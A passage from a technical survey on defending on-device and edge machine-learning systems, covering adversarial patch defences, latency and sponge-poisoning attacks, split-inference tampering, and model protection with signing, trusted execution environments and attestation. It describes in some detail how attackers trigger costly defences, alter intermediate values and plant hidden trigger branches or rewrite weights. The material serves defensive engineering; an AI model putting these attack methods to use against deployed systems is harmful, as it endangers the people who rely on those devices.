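| 3 | 5.8% | 1.7 m | 6.7 m |
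| 5 | 7.9% | 2.8 m | 11.1 m |

With a one-frame wait, the defence started almost every time the ordinary model briefly lost an object, which removed much of the saving. The distances help explain why the on-demand mode did worse in the simulator at high speed and low frame rates.

The private-road results were also better than those from a third-party vehicle security challenge, where two patches succeeded 72% and 76% of the time against the ordinary model and about 34% of the time against the on-demand mode. In the challenge, a wide-angle lens made the sign smaller in the picture.

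The trigger fires when a detected object vanishes, so it misses objects that the model has never detected. On the private road, the ordinary model detected the sign from 20 to 12 metres away, and the patch started working only at closer range. The delivery robot would have no such earlier detection of a person who steps out from behind a parked van wearing an effective patch. Wu and colleagues suggest running the copies periodically as a fallback. A ten-copy check takes about 185 ms, so the robot would have to spread it over several frames to keep to a 100 ms deadline. A detector that examines single frames, such as SpaNN, could also cover this case, but it would add its own false alarms.

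AdROD defends only against attacks that hide real objects, not against patterns that make the model detect an object that isn't there. Such false objects create a different problem for the trigger.

### The trigger as a target

An attacker may be able to trigger the defence on purpose. Wu and colleagues note that a false detection can activate AdROD if it appears briefly and then vanishes. This kind of activation also takes the most computation. When a patch hides a real sign, AdROD can stop after the first few copies because the sign is detected in one of them. If there is no sign, AdROD runs all ten copies on every frame until it deactivates, and each frame takes 186 ms. Someone at the roadside might trigger this without any adversarial pattern, by repeatedly holding up a picture of a stop sign and quickly covering it. Wu and colleagues did not test this attack.

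*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurements, though for a different trigger. It studied a system in which a small model on a Jetson board classifies images and passes those it is unsure about to a larger model on a server. Changes of up to 8/255 raised the share of images passed on from 46.3% to 99.9%, and changes of only 0.5/255 had about the same effect. An attacker who could see only whether the system passed an image on, and who tried up to 30 random changes per image, reached 88.5%.

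The average computing time per image only doubled, but the server had been close to its limit. In a simulation where half the requests came from the attacker, the 99th-percentile delay for honest users rose from 166 ms to 1,737 ms. The researchers also put twelve simple filter settings, such as JPEG compression, in front of the trigger, but adaptive attacks defeated all of them.

These changes were digital, so the experiment doesn't show that a printed pattern could do the same through a camera. It does suggest that anyone who can submit image files, like the applicant in the identity-app example, can easily set off a trigger based on a model's confidence.

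### Attacks that waste time without using the trigger

An attacker can also slow down the ordinary model or its tracker. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys such attacks and finds that in most of them, the input makes one step of the processing handle far more items than usual, sometimes without changing the final answer.

In many object detectors, that step is non-maximum suppression, which compares the many overlapping boxes the model proposes and keeps the best one for each object. The number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of boxes. *Overload* (2023) points out that the running time is negligible on high-end graphics cards but matters on edge devices. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) describes a version that switches between the graphics chip and the main processor for every box it keeps.

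The effect on the whole system is usually much smaller than the effect on one step. One attack in the survey raised the number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000, or 188 times as many, but the total time on a desktop graphics card rose only from 15.2 ms to 41.4 ms. If the attacked step normally takes a share f of the total time T, and the attack makes it A times slower, the system misses a deadline D only when:

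**A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f**

An attacker who first triggers AdROD needs a much smaller slowdown to make a frame miss its deadline. Suppose the deadline is 100 ms and non-maximum suppression takes 10% of the processing time. The attacker has to slow that step about 60-fold when AdROD is idle and a frame takes 15 ms, but only about fivefold when AdROD is active and a frame takes 72 ms.

Gu and colleagues also describe an independent test of four published box-flooding attacks on seven hardware platforms and 15 YOLO models. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes, so the attacker has to know the exact model. According to the test's calculations, no attack could generate enough boxes to make the detector miss a deadline of 100 to 500 ms when non-maximum suppression ran on the graphics chip. On a main processor, the delay could reach two seconds with YOLOv5, which passes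 on up to 25,000 boxes, but stayed below half a second with YOLOv8, which passes on up to 8,000. A builder can therefore remove much of the risk by choosing a recent model and running non-maximum suppression on the graphics chip. The training method in *Can't Slow me Down* also helps, raising the speed of a Jetson Orin NX under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second.

Trackers are a more serious weakness because false objects stay in memory from frame to frame. An attack called SlowTrack raised the average number of tracked objects on a Jetson AGX Orin from about 20 to 1,678, and the tracking time from 3.3 ms to 140 ms. AdROD's trigger relies on a tracker, so false objects could both slow it down and fill its watch list. But when a similar attack was tried on newer models without non-maximum suppression, they missed no 33 ms deadlines with pixel changes of up to 8/255. Sustained misses occurred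 only at 32/255, a change people can usually see.

**Sponge attacks** try to increase a model's energy use. Many networks turn negative values into zeros, and some accelerators save power by skipping multiplications with zero. In sponge poisoning, an attacker who controls part of the training trains the model to produce fewer zeros, so it uses more energy on every input while its accuracy hardly changes. The attack has little effect on hardware that doesn't skip zeros.

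*Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested the attack on two phone chips. On a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, the same workload used 16% of the battery with a clean MobileNetV3 model and up to 21% with a poisoned one. Results on the older Snapdragon 845 were inconclusive.

Even the result for the newer chip is doubtful. The same paper's current and voltage readings show that the most strongly poisoned model drew 12% more power during the main part of the run but finished 9% sooner, so it used only about 2% more energy. Evidence from phones is scarce, and Huang and colleagues' survey of phone AI lists only one representative work on energy and delay attacks. A builder who outsources training can still check for poisoning with little effort by comparing the model's energy use with that of a clean model of the same design. Checking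 against a fixed limit is not enough, because *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) shows that an attacker can tune the model to stay within one.

### Limiting what the defence can spend

A limit on time or work has an advantage over a detector because it doesn't require identifying which inputs are attacks. However, the limit must apply before the computationally intensive step. One common YOLO package keeps at most 300 detections by default, but it discards the rest only after non-maximum suppression has processed every candidate box.

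TrackShield, a defence against SlowTrack, limits how many objects enter each matching step of the tracker. The limits alone cut the tracking time under attack from 140 ms to 12.6 ms, and removing likely false objects reduced it to 6.3 ms. TrackShield did not restore the tracker's accuracy, and nobody has tested it against an adaptive attack. Limits can also discard real objects. In another experiment, a limit that almost eliminated the delay kept only 42% of the detections on clean video.

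For AdROD on the Xavier, a limit of four copies keeps each frame within 83 ms. When Wu and colleagues applied the on-demand mode to another object detector, Faster R-CNN, the same limit reduced attack success from 63.5% to 7.1%, so the defence can still work with a low limit. However, if heat slowed the board by 40%, four copies would take 138 ms. The software should therefore check the clock before starting each copy, and start it only if enough time remains for the slowest copy measured in testing.

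Limiting the time per frame helps meet the deadline but saves little battery energy. Suppose the delivery robot runs AdROD on this board at ten frames a second, and an attacker sets off the trigger continuously. The robot has a 100 Wh battery and uses 10 W for its motors and other parts, plus 15 W whenever the processor is busy.

| Situation | Longest frame | Processor busy | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|
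| No attack | 15 ms | 15% | 8.2 hours |
| Attack, no limits | 186 ms | 100% | 4.0 hours |
| Attack, at most four copies | 83 ms | 83% | 4.5 hours |
| Attack, at most four copies and a cool-down | 83 ms | 21% | 7.6 hours |

The cool-down in the last row works like a prepaid account, which engineers call a token bucket. Each frame that uses the copies costs one token. The account holds at most B tokens and gains R tokens a second, so in W seconds the defence can run on no more than:

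**B + R · W frames**

With B = 20 and R = 1, the robot can run the defence on every frame for about two seconds, and after that on one frame in ten. In an hour, it can defend at most 3,620 of its 36,000 frames.

Any such limit also affects people who are not attacking. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues used token buckets and priority rules to protect their server. When they added a shared limit for all users who had not logged in, the 99th-percentile delay for honest users under a flood of requests fell from about 1.6 seconds to 85 ms. But the server then refused 52.1% of legitimate requests from users who had not logged in, up from 2.8%. People in front of a camera cannot be made to log in, so the camera has no trusted group to reserve capacity for.

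An attacker could also use up the robot's tokens with a decoy and then show the real patch. When the tokens run out, the robot must enter a defined safe state rather than go back to relying on the ordinary model. For example, it could treat the missing object as still present at its predicted position and drive at walking pace until the account has refilled. If the time limit stops the search on a single frame, keeping the predicted position may be enough.

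Attackers can also target the safe state, a risk Gu and colleagues raise about fallbacks in general. If the robot stops whenever its tokens run out, anyone can use a picture of a stop sign to make it block a pavement. Slowing down instead gives an attacker less to gain, provided the robot can still brake in time for a person it detects late.

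## Dividing the defence between device, gateway and cloud

A device that lacks the resources to run its own defence may be able to offload the work to a larger computer. The device can check each input and send on only those that pass, or it can send everything to a gateway or cloud server, which has plenty of computing power.

How to divide the defence depends largely on where the main model runs. If it runs on a server, the device has to send the images there anyway, and a check on the device can only reduce the traffic. If it runs on the device, a remote check adds a trip across the network before the device can act. Suppose the delivery robot compresses each frame to 100 KB and has a 10 Mbit/s mobile connection. Sending one frame takes 80 ms. If network delay and the check add another 40 ms, the total of 120 ms misses a 100 ms deadline, so the robot has to decide about braking without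 the server.

| | Check on the device | Check on a gateway | Check in the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added delay | Detection on a slow processor | Short network trip and fast detection | Long network trip and fast detection |
| Radio energy | Saved on rejected inputs, spent on detection | Full cost of sending, over a short link | Full cost of sending, perhaps over a mobile link |
| Privacy | Rejected inputs stay on the device | Data can stay on the site | The operator receives everything |
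| If the network fails | The check still works | Works if only the internet link is down | The check stops |
| Updates | Every device needs new software | One update per site | One update |

A detector in the cloud also stays out of the attacker's hands, unlike one that ships with the device.

### RobustEdge, a 12 KB detector

In *RobustEdge*, Moitra, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023) designed a detector for devices that only collect images and send them to a model in the cloud for classification. The detector is a separate network of three small layers, with about 6,000 16-bit weights that take up about 12 KB.

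The detector reduces each layer's outputs to their average size. Training adjusts one layer at a time, pushing this average towards 0.1 for natural images and towards a higher value for images attacked with PGD: 0.9 in the first layer, 1.3 in the second and 2 in the third.

The detector can stop early. It compares the image's score at the first layer with the scores of 1,000 natural images. If the score is below their 62nd percentile, the device sends the image to the cloud. If it is above their 97th percentile, the device blocks the image. Anything in between goes to the second layer, which applies the same rule. The third layer has a single threshold, at the 92nd percentile of the natural images' scores.

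The table gives the area under the curve, the same measure used for Ptolemy. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are collections of small pictures in 100 and 200 classes, respectively.

| Attack | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.972 | 0.978 |
| PGD, changes up to 4/255 | 0.965 | 0.973 |
| PGD, changes up to 16/255 | 0.980 | 0.978 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| AutoAttack | 0.80 | 0.71 |
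| Random noise | 0.973 | 0.975 |

The detector does well against PGD and similar attacks but much worse against attacks that work differently. In the last row, random noise scores as high as a real attack, so the detector might block grainy pictures taken at night. None of these attacks targeted the detector itself. Moitra and colleagues call some of them white-box, but only because they computed those attacks on the same classifier they used to generate the training attacks.

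A threshold at the 92nd percentile should flag about 8% of natural images, and the reported results fit that. The paper gives F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms:

**F1 = 2 · caught / (2 · caught + false alarms + missed)**

If the detector caught every attack and raised 800 false alarms on 10,000 images of each kind, it would score 20,000 / 20,800 = 0.962, which matches the score reported for FGSM. At the same rates, if one image in 1,000 were an attack, the detector would flag about 81 of every 1,000 images, and 80 of those would be harmless.

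For the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-100, the detector's F1 score is 0.721. With 8% false alarms, that means it caught only about 61% of the attacks and missed about 39%. Yet the paper also reports that 6% of these attacks both escaped detection and fooled the classifier. Without the detector, 89% fooled the classifier, so at most another 11% could have escaped harmlessly, which would bring the total missed to no more than 17%. The two results are hard to reconcile, and a builder would be safer assuming the 61% detection rate.

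### When checking first saves energy

Moitra and colleagues claim that RobustEdge uses 25 times less energy for detection than earlier methods and makes the whole system over 166 times more energy-efficient. Both figures come from a simulated custom chip.

The factor of 25 compares RobustEdge with a detector attached to the large classifier in the cloud. It matters little for the device's battery, because the device uses no energy for detection when the cloud does it.

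The factor of 166 cannot apply to the whole system. Sending one small image takes 6.8 mJ, so sending 10,000 natural and 10,000 attacked images takes 136 J. Blocking every attacked image only halves that. Including the server's detection energy does not explain the factor either, because the most demanding earlier detector in the comparison used 64 times as much energy as RobustEdge, so the overall ratio is still below 64. The figure probably excludes the natural images, which the device still has to send.

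A simple rule shows when checking first pays off. Let a be the share of inputs that are attacks, c the share of attacks the detector catches, E_d the energy to check one input and E_t the energy to send it. Sending everything costs E_t per input. Checking first costs E_d + (1 − a·c)·E_t, if there are no false alarms. Checking first therefore saves energy only when:

**a · c > E_d / E_t**

Moitra and colleagues also ran the detector on a Raspberry Pi 4. Running all three layers took 1.3 ms and drew an extra 120 mA, while sending an image over Wi-Fi took 3.5 ms and 160 mA. At the 12 V they list, a full check uses 1.87 mJ and sending uses 6.72 mJ. (A Raspberry Pi 4 normally runs on 5 V, but the voltage cancels out of the ratio.) Stopping early cut the detection energy by 66%, to about 0.64 mJ, so the ratio of detection energy to sending energy, E_d / E_t, is about 9.5%. Even a perfect detector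 would save energy only if at least roughly one image in ten were an attack.

The table applies these figures to 1,000 images, assuming that the detector catches every attack and raises no false alarms.

| Share of images attacked | Send everything | Check first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 6.72 J | 4.00 J | −41% |
| 10% | 6.72 J | 6.68 J | −1% |
| 1% | 6.72 J | 7.29 J | +8% |
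| 0.1% | 6.72 J | 7.35 J | +9% |

When one picture in 1,000 is an attack, the detector raises the device's energy use by 9%. Including false alarms lowers the total to 6.81 J because the device withholds 80 harmless pictures, but that is still slightly more than it would use to send everything.

On this hardware, checking images before sending them is harder to justify when the images are larger. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many pixels as the 32 × 32 images in the test, so a check would take about 31 mJ if detection energy grows in proportion. The paper's figures for 3 KB and 12 KB images suggest that sending the image, compressed to 20 KB, would take around 20 mJ. Checking first could then never save energy.

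A less efficient radio lowers the break-even point. If sending a small image took 100 times as much energy, as it might over a slow long-range link, the break-even point would fall to about one attack in 1,000.

The detector is more useful if the main model runs on the device, which sends only flagged images to the cloud for a second check. For 1,000 images with one attack, detection takes 0.64 J and sending 81 flagged images takes 0.54 J, a total of 1.18 J instead of 6.72 J. A false alarm causes one extra upload but no loss of data. However, the server never receives attacks that the small detector misses, and an attacker who can trigger the detector at will can force the device to send every image, as in the GateDrain experiments.

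### EdgeShield, and why it suits a gateway

*EdgeShield* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the first two convolutional layers of VGG-16, a large image classifier, to detect adversarial patches. It averages the layers' final outputs over all channels at each position in the image and takes the highest average. Patches tend to cause unusually strong activity, so EdgeShield flags an image if its highest average exceeds a threshold that 95% of clean images stay below. Setting the threshold requires no attacked images and no training.

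The test patches covered 6% of each picture, and half of the test pictures had one. EdgeShield's F1 score was about 97.4% or higher for patches designed against five networks. A detector that caught every patch with 5% false alarms would score 97.6%, so EdgeShield missed very few. But with four layers instead of two, the score for one of the patches fell to 55.5%.

| Processor | Detection | Full VGG-16 |
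|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card | 1.1 ms, 282 mJ | 2.9 ms, 976 mJ |
| Intel i9-12900KF desktop processor | 9.5 ms, 995 mJ | 58.6 ms, 7,088 mJ |
| Apple M2 | 25.8 ms, 175 mJ | 98.8 ms, 392 mJ |

Zhong and colleagues report speedups of up to 30 times and energy savings of up to 97%. Both figures come from a different detector, the first layer of MobileNetV2, running on the M2. The full MobileNetV2 took 154 ms on the M2, longer than the far larger VGG-16, which suggests that the software ran it inefficiently. The first-layer detector also scored only 83% against the hardest patch.

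The tests did not include an embedded board, and the M2 is a laptop chip. Even on the M2, one check uses nearly nine times the 20 mJ needed to send a compressed image over Wi-Fi, so a device would not save energy by checking images before sending them, even if every image were an attack.

The timings look better for a gateway. At 9.5 ms per image, a desktop processor could check about 105 images a second, enough for ten cameras at ten frames a second. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would flag about five harmless images every second, so the gateway should pass flagged images to a slower check rather than discard them.

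### Splitting the model itself

Some systems run the first few layers of the model on the device and send the resulting values, called features, to a server that runs the rest. The device does much less computation, but traffic does not always fall. One layer of VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, produces 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 values. At 8 bits each, they take up 100 KB, five times the size of the compressed photograph. Designers often add a narrow layer at the split to shrink the data.

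A server that receives only intermediate values, not the picture itself, may still be able to rebuild a close likeness of the picture. The attack in *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) learns to do this from fewer than 4,096 pairs of images and intermediate values, without access to the model's weights. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) points out that the same technique can be useful, for example when a person needs to view what the camera recorded.

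Encryption can keep the values secret from the server as well. In *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026), only the device holds the key, so the servers compute on encrypted values. An ordinary detector on those servers could not read the values, so the builder may have to choose between privacy and inspection.

A split model also needs the network for every answer, so a device with a safety task needs a small complete model to fall back on when the connection is down.

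### Attacks on values in transit

An attacker between the device and the server can change the intermediate values without altering the input image. Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*, compared this with attacking the image itself. The table shows how often PGD succeeded when no value could change by more than 0.003.

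| Place of attack | VGG16 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 98.8% | 88.1% |
| After the first block | 50.3% | 65.5% |
| After the third block | 22.3% | 43.1% |
| After the last block | 6.5% | 1.6% |

A later split leaves more computation to the device, and it looks much safer only if the attacker makes small changes to the intermediate values. People don't look at these values, so an attacker has little reason to keep the changes small. With a limit of 0.015 on the changes, the attack success rate after the third block rose to 93.5% on VGG16 and 98.5% on ResNet152.

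Yousefi, Mounesan and Debroy (2025), in *AdVAR-DNN*, designed an attack without such a limit. The attacker first records values from the link and uses them to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a short code and reconstructs it. To attack, they compress the genuine values to a code z₀, mix in the code z₁ of another recording, and send on the reconstruction of:

**z = (1 − ν) · z₀ + ν · z₁**

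A higher ν means a stronger attack. In later tests, reported in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, Yousefi and Debroy (2026) found this attack more effective at later splits, the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' result. The results probably differ because only one of the attacks had a size limit. A late split therefore does not protect against an attacker who can replace the values completely.

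The same tests suggest that part of the damage comes from poor reconstruction. When the attacker mixed in nothing (ν = 0), the reported success rate was already 77% for VGG19, 83% for AlexNet and 97% for MobileNet at the earliest split tested.

### Recomputing part of the work: SHEATH

*SHEATH*, by Asif, Kazmi and colleagues, considers a model spread over several small devices, such as a group of drones, with one layer on each. The links between them are secure, but an attacker may control one of the devices.

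A trusted device takes the same input as the suspect device, recomputes a small part of the suspect device's layer (for example, five of its 64 filters) and compares the results. Both devices should get identical numbers, so any difference counts as an attack. If the results differ, a small recovery network estimates the outputs of the other 59 filters and sends the repaired set to the next device.

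On handwritten digits, checking one filter detected about 95% of the attacks, with no false alarms in the reported tests, and checking five detected over 99%. In one test, heavy noise reduced the model's accuracy from 98.9% to 18.4%, and recovery restored it to 97.6%.

The obvious alternative is to recompute the whole layer. Asif and colleagues measured 0.203 seconds for detection, 0.463 seconds for recovery and 0.278 seconds for full duplication. If q is the share of inputs that need recovery, SHEATH is faster only when:

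**0.203 + q · 0.463 < 0.278**

This holds for q below about 16%. But under attack SHEATH takes 0.67 seconds, more than twice as long as duplication, and only estimates the values. Duplication gives the exact values and checks every filter, so duplicating the layer is the better choice for a builder who can spare the extra 75 ms.

The attacks in these tests spread noise at random. An attacker who knew which five filters the trusted device checks could escape detection by altering only the other 59. If the device instead picked five filters at random each time, it would catch an attacker who altered ten filters about 59% of the time.

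SHEATH's check for identical numbers may also fail on real hardware, because different processors can round decimal numbers slightly differently. The experiments simulated all the devices on one computer, where this problem would not arise. Whole-number arithmetic in a quantized model would make exact comparison easier. SHEATH also fails if the attacker controls two devices in a row, because the trusted device then has no reliable input to recompute from.

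### Detecting altered values on a noisy link

Yousefi and Debroy put their detector on the server to catch the attack on values in transit. The detector uses its own autoencoder, trained on genuine values. Altered values tend to reconstruct badly and produce unusual codes.

Interference on the link can have the same effect. In a first experiment, noise raised a simple detector's false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 30.1%. This noise comes in bursts that badly corrupt a few values and leave the rest alone, so the improved detector adds measurements that a few extreme values hardly affect. One is the median absolute deviation of the reconstruction errors R:

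**MAD = median of |Rᵢ − median(R)|**

For errors of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, the mean is 1.8 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1. If a burst turns the 3 into 100, the mean rises to 21.2 but the MAD stays at 1. A final classifier learns the normal range of all the measurements together and flags anything outside it.

The table shows the area under the curve for strong attacks (ν = 0.8). A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

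| Network and split | Noise | Improved detector | Without the noise measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, layer 18 | Severe | 0.994 | 0.662 |
| VGG19, layer 20 | Moderate | 0.815 | 0.443 |
| VGG19, layer 20 | Severe | 0.555 | 0.314 |
| AlexNet, layer 3 | Severe | 0.953 | 0.534 |
| AlexNet, layer 10 | Severe | 0.567 | 0.577 |
| MobileNet, layer 40 | Severe | 0.981 | 0.918 |

Moving the split in VGG19 by two layers turns a nearly perfect detector into one barely better than guessing, so a builder would have to test the exact split the product uses. Detection takes 6.5 to 46.9 ms per input on a server with a graphics card, depending mainly on how many values the device sends.

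### What message authentication already solves

Ordinary message authentication stops this attack more reliably. The device and server share a secret key, which the device uses to compute a short tag from each message. The server recomputes the tag on arrival. An attacker without the key cannot produce a valid tag for altered values, however natural they look. TLS 1.3, the standard protocol for secure internet connections, does this automatically and also encrypts the data.

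A device that can run its share of the model can also compute a 16-byte authentication tag. Authenticating 100 KB takes roughly a few million processor cycles, while the first layers of VGG19 take billions of multiplications. Yousefi and colleagues argue that small devices lack the energy and computing power for effective encryption, which is a fair objection to methods that let a server compute on encrypted values, but not to authentication.

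Authentication also removes most of the noise problem, because the server rejects a damaged message and can request it again. A statistical detector makes more sense on links designed to tolerate damaged data, or as a check on the devices themselves.

| What the attacker does | Message authentication | Recomputing the layer | Statistical detector on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters values on the link | Stops it | Detects it, if the checker has the original input | May detect it |
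| Controls the device that computes the values | No help, because the device has the key | Detects it, if the checker has a reliable input | May detect it |
| Resends an old, genuine message | Stops it if messages carry a counter | No help if the checker's input is old too | No help, because the values are genuine |
| Blocks messages | No help | No help | No help |
| Holds a patch up to the camera | No help | No help, because both devices compute the same values | Untested |

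The last row describes the main threat to most cameras. A device that photographs a patched sign will compute the misleading values correctly and attach a valid tag to them, so the system still needs a filter, a detector or a hardened model. The second row also covers an attacker who has extracted the key from a device they own. Each device should therefore have its own key, so the operator can block one device without replacing the keys in the others.

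## Protecting the model and its defence from tampering

A detector or a hardened model is useful only if the device runs the version that the builder tested. An attacker who can change the device's files or memory could raise a detector's threshold until it never flags anything. Isolation prevents this by keeping the model and its defence where other software can't read or change them. It doesn't stop malicious images, which enter an isolated model like any other input, so an adversarial patch that makes a model miss a stop sign will still work when that model runs inside a trusted execution environment.

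Isolating the model makes it harder to design an adversarial patch. Zhou, Gao and colleagues found that their attacks on Android models were far less successful when computed on a similar public model instead of a copy of the app's own model. Attackers who can't copy the model have to use that weaker method or send repeated queries to a device they own.

Isolation also blocks changes to the model. Huang and colleagues describe TYPHON, an attack that rewrites selected weights without affecting how the model handles ordinary inputs, and DeepPayload, which adds a hidden branch that responds to a trigger. Isolating only the model would not stop an attacker from inserting malicious code into the app's resizing or colour scaling, so the preprocessing needs protection too.

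The table lists the main protections in rough order of cost.

| Measure | What it protects | When an attacker can reach the model again |
|---|---|---|
| Signed files | The stored model, against changes | At any time to read it, and after loading to change it |
| Encryption bound to the device | The stored model, against copying | When the app decrypts it |
| Obfuscation | The model's structure and weights, against inspection | During every inference |
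| Trusted execution environment | The running model, against the main operating system | If the protected software has a flaw |
| Protected virtual machine | The same, with more memory | If the virtual machine or the software isolating it has a flaw |
| Remote attestation | The model's owner, against sending it to altered software | If someone exploits the approved software later |

### Signing, encryption and obfuscation

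The builder signs a model file with a private key, and the device uses the matching public key to check the file before loading it. The signature should also cover the detector, its threshold, the preprocessing settings and the list of labels. Otherwise an attacker could swap two labels and make a correct model output the wrong road sign. The device should check a version number as well, because an old model with a known weakness still has a valid signature.

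Most of the checking time goes into computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. In *SecDeep*, Liu, Garcia and colleagues (2021) tested such a check on a HiKey 960 development board with models of 5 to 138 MB. The check added less than 8% to the loading time and nothing to the time per image. Their prototype used MD5, but attackers can construct two files with the same MD5 hash, so a new product should use SHA-256 instead.

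Signing may be enough for a sensor that monitors the sound of a motor. According to an earlier survey summarized by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, obfuscation is too demanding for microcontrollers, but secure boot and hardware read and write protection are practical.

Encryption hides the contents of the stored model file. The key stays in the device's security hardware, so a file copied to another phone is useless. At about 1 GB a second, decrypting a 17 MB vision model takes 17 ms and a 1.5 GB language model 1.5 seconds. Memory use may be a bigger problem than decryption time. A runtime can read unencrypted weights directly from a file, but decrypted weights occupy the app's own memory and count towards Android's limits. Tools such as ModelXtractor, which Huang and colleagues describe, can also find the decrypted weights in memory while the app runs.

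Obfuscation makes the model hard to interpret even in memory, for example by renaming its parts and adding useless layers. According to Huang and colleagues, one tool, ModelObfuscator, slowed models by only about 1% but used about 20% more memory and added 3–60 MB to the app. Later research showed that attackers could get around it by observing the app as it ran. With a newer tool, DynaMO, attackers extracted 52.52% of the weights instead of 98.76%, but memory use rose by 28.1%. Obfuscation is unlikely ever to give complete protection, because the obfuscated model still has to compute the same answers as the original.

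MMGuard instead ties a model to one app, so that a stolen copy gives useless answers and an altered one fails to load. It added an average of 449 ms to start-up and worked automatically on 37 of 43 Android apps. But its check runs inside the app, where the phone's owner may be able to remove it.

### Trusted execution environments

On Arm chips, the usual trusted execution environment is TrustZone, which divides the processor and its memory into a normal world and a secure world. A model in the secure world stays hidden during inference even if an attacker controls the main operating system. But the device reserves the secure memory at start-up, and *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives its typical size as 10–32 MB. Accelerators also usually stay in the normal world.

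Few models fit in secure memory. SqueezeNet, the smallest of the seven models that Liu and colleagues tested, is a 5 MB file but needed 28 MB to run without acceleration. With the graphics chip, one model needed 821 MB. Their system, SecDeep, therefore uses 16 MB of secure memory and puts only the code that handles the picture's values there. This reduces the code that has to be trusted from 232,000 lines to about 1,000. The rest runs outside secure memory, where SecDeep encrypts the picture data and checks the hashes of the code and model. SecDeep protects the user's data and stops changes to the model, but does not hide it.

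Liu and colleagues report that SecDeep was 3 to 5 times slower than an unprotected graphics chip, but their chart shows it was 6.6 times slower for MobileNet V1 (590 ms compared with 89 ms). They also describe SecDeep as 16 to 172 times faster than running without acceleration, but that baseline took about 21 seconds per image with MobileNet V1. Unprotected, optimized code on the main processor was faster than SecDeep for all but one model. The graphics chip's driver was not fully open, so the prototype only simulated secure access to the chip.

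Language models need a much larger amount of secure memory. If their weights stay there permanently, other apps lose that memory, but if the device restores them for every request, the user has to wait. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) designed TZ-LLM to ease this problem by restoring the weights in a pipeline and letting the secure and normal worlds take turns on the neural accelerator. According to Huang and colleagues, it adds a delay of 5.2–28.3% for the first token and 1.3–4.9% for later ones.

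### Protected virtual machines

A hypervisor is software that runs beneath the operating system and divides a computer into virtual machines, each with its own memory. Android's hypervisor, pKVM, can create a protected virtual machine whose memory even Android cannot read.

Moon and colleagues' system, ASGARD, extends pKVM so that a protected virtual machine can take over the neural accelerator. ASGARD resets the accelerator whenever control of it changes, so that no part of the model remains there. The researchers tested it on an RK3588S, an existing Arm chip, and gave each virtual machine 512 MB. MobileNetV1 took 2.01% longer than without protection, not counting the time to pass the image in and the answer out.

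The slowdown depends on how often the accelerator has to stop. When it reaches an operation it doesn't support, it interrupts the main processor, and the interrupt passes through the untrusted operating system. A small text-generating model left the protected area 38 times per step and ran 33.9% slower. Grouping the unsupported operations reduced this to 20 exits and a 3.3% slowdown. A detector built from unusual operations could add exits again, so it needs testing inside the virtual machine.

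Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture builds support for protected virtual machines, called realms, into the processor. In *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025), Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues ran eight models in realms and counted 17–22% more instructions than in ordinary virtual machines. No chip with the feature existed yet, so they used Arm's simulator, which does not reproduce the delays of a real memory system. Their figures are therefore rough estimates and can't be compared with ASGARD's 2%.

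Realms can be much larger than TrustZone's secure memory, and they need to be, because each holds an operating system and libraries as well as the model. A 9 MB image classifier needed a 300 MB realm, and a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters needed 2,000 MB. A 261 MB speech model needed 3,650 MB, almost half the memory of an 8 GB phone. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) points out that realms also protect only work on the main processor unless the designer extends them to an accelerator.

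Abdollahi and colleagues also tested how much hiding the weights hinders an attacker who is trying to find out whether a picture was in the training data. The attacker's success rate fell by an average of 8.3 percentage points, but individual results ranged from a fall of 34 points to a rise of 11. They did not test adversarial inputs, and they note that a realm does not protect the source of the input.

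None of these three studies defends against side channels, such as a chip's power use. This gap matters most when the attacker owns the hardware. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026) starts from the fact that edge AI moves the model, customer data and authority over the system onto hardware the customer owns. A customer who wants to copy the model has plenty of time and can open the case.

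### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a model's owner check a device's software before sending it the model. In Abdollahi and colleagues' design, it works as follows:

1. The device downloads an approved virtual machine and starts it as a realm.
2. The realm opens an encrypted connection to the model's owner.
3. Trusted firmware on the device produces a report on the realm's initial contents and on the firmware itself.
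4. The owner checks the report and, if it is satisfactory, sends the model through the encrypted connection.

This adds a network exchange during set-up but no extra work during each inference. The report covers only how the realm started, so it would not show if someone had since exploited a flaw in the approved software.

Hashing a 1.5 GB language model to check for tampering takes 1.5 seconds at 1 GB a second, which is acceptable at start-up but too slow to repeat before every answer. *AttestLLM* (2025) proposes a more efficient way to check models with billions of parameters.

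Attestation would let the bank confirm that the genuine model had produced the answer. It would not solve the identity app's main problem, which is that the applicant chooses the picture.

### Protecting only part of a model

Putting only part of a model in the protected area saves secure memory and leaves most of the computation on the accelerator. Huang and colleagues describe NNSplitter, which keeps just 0.002% of the weights in trusted hardware. Without those weights, the exposed part of the model was only 10% accurate.

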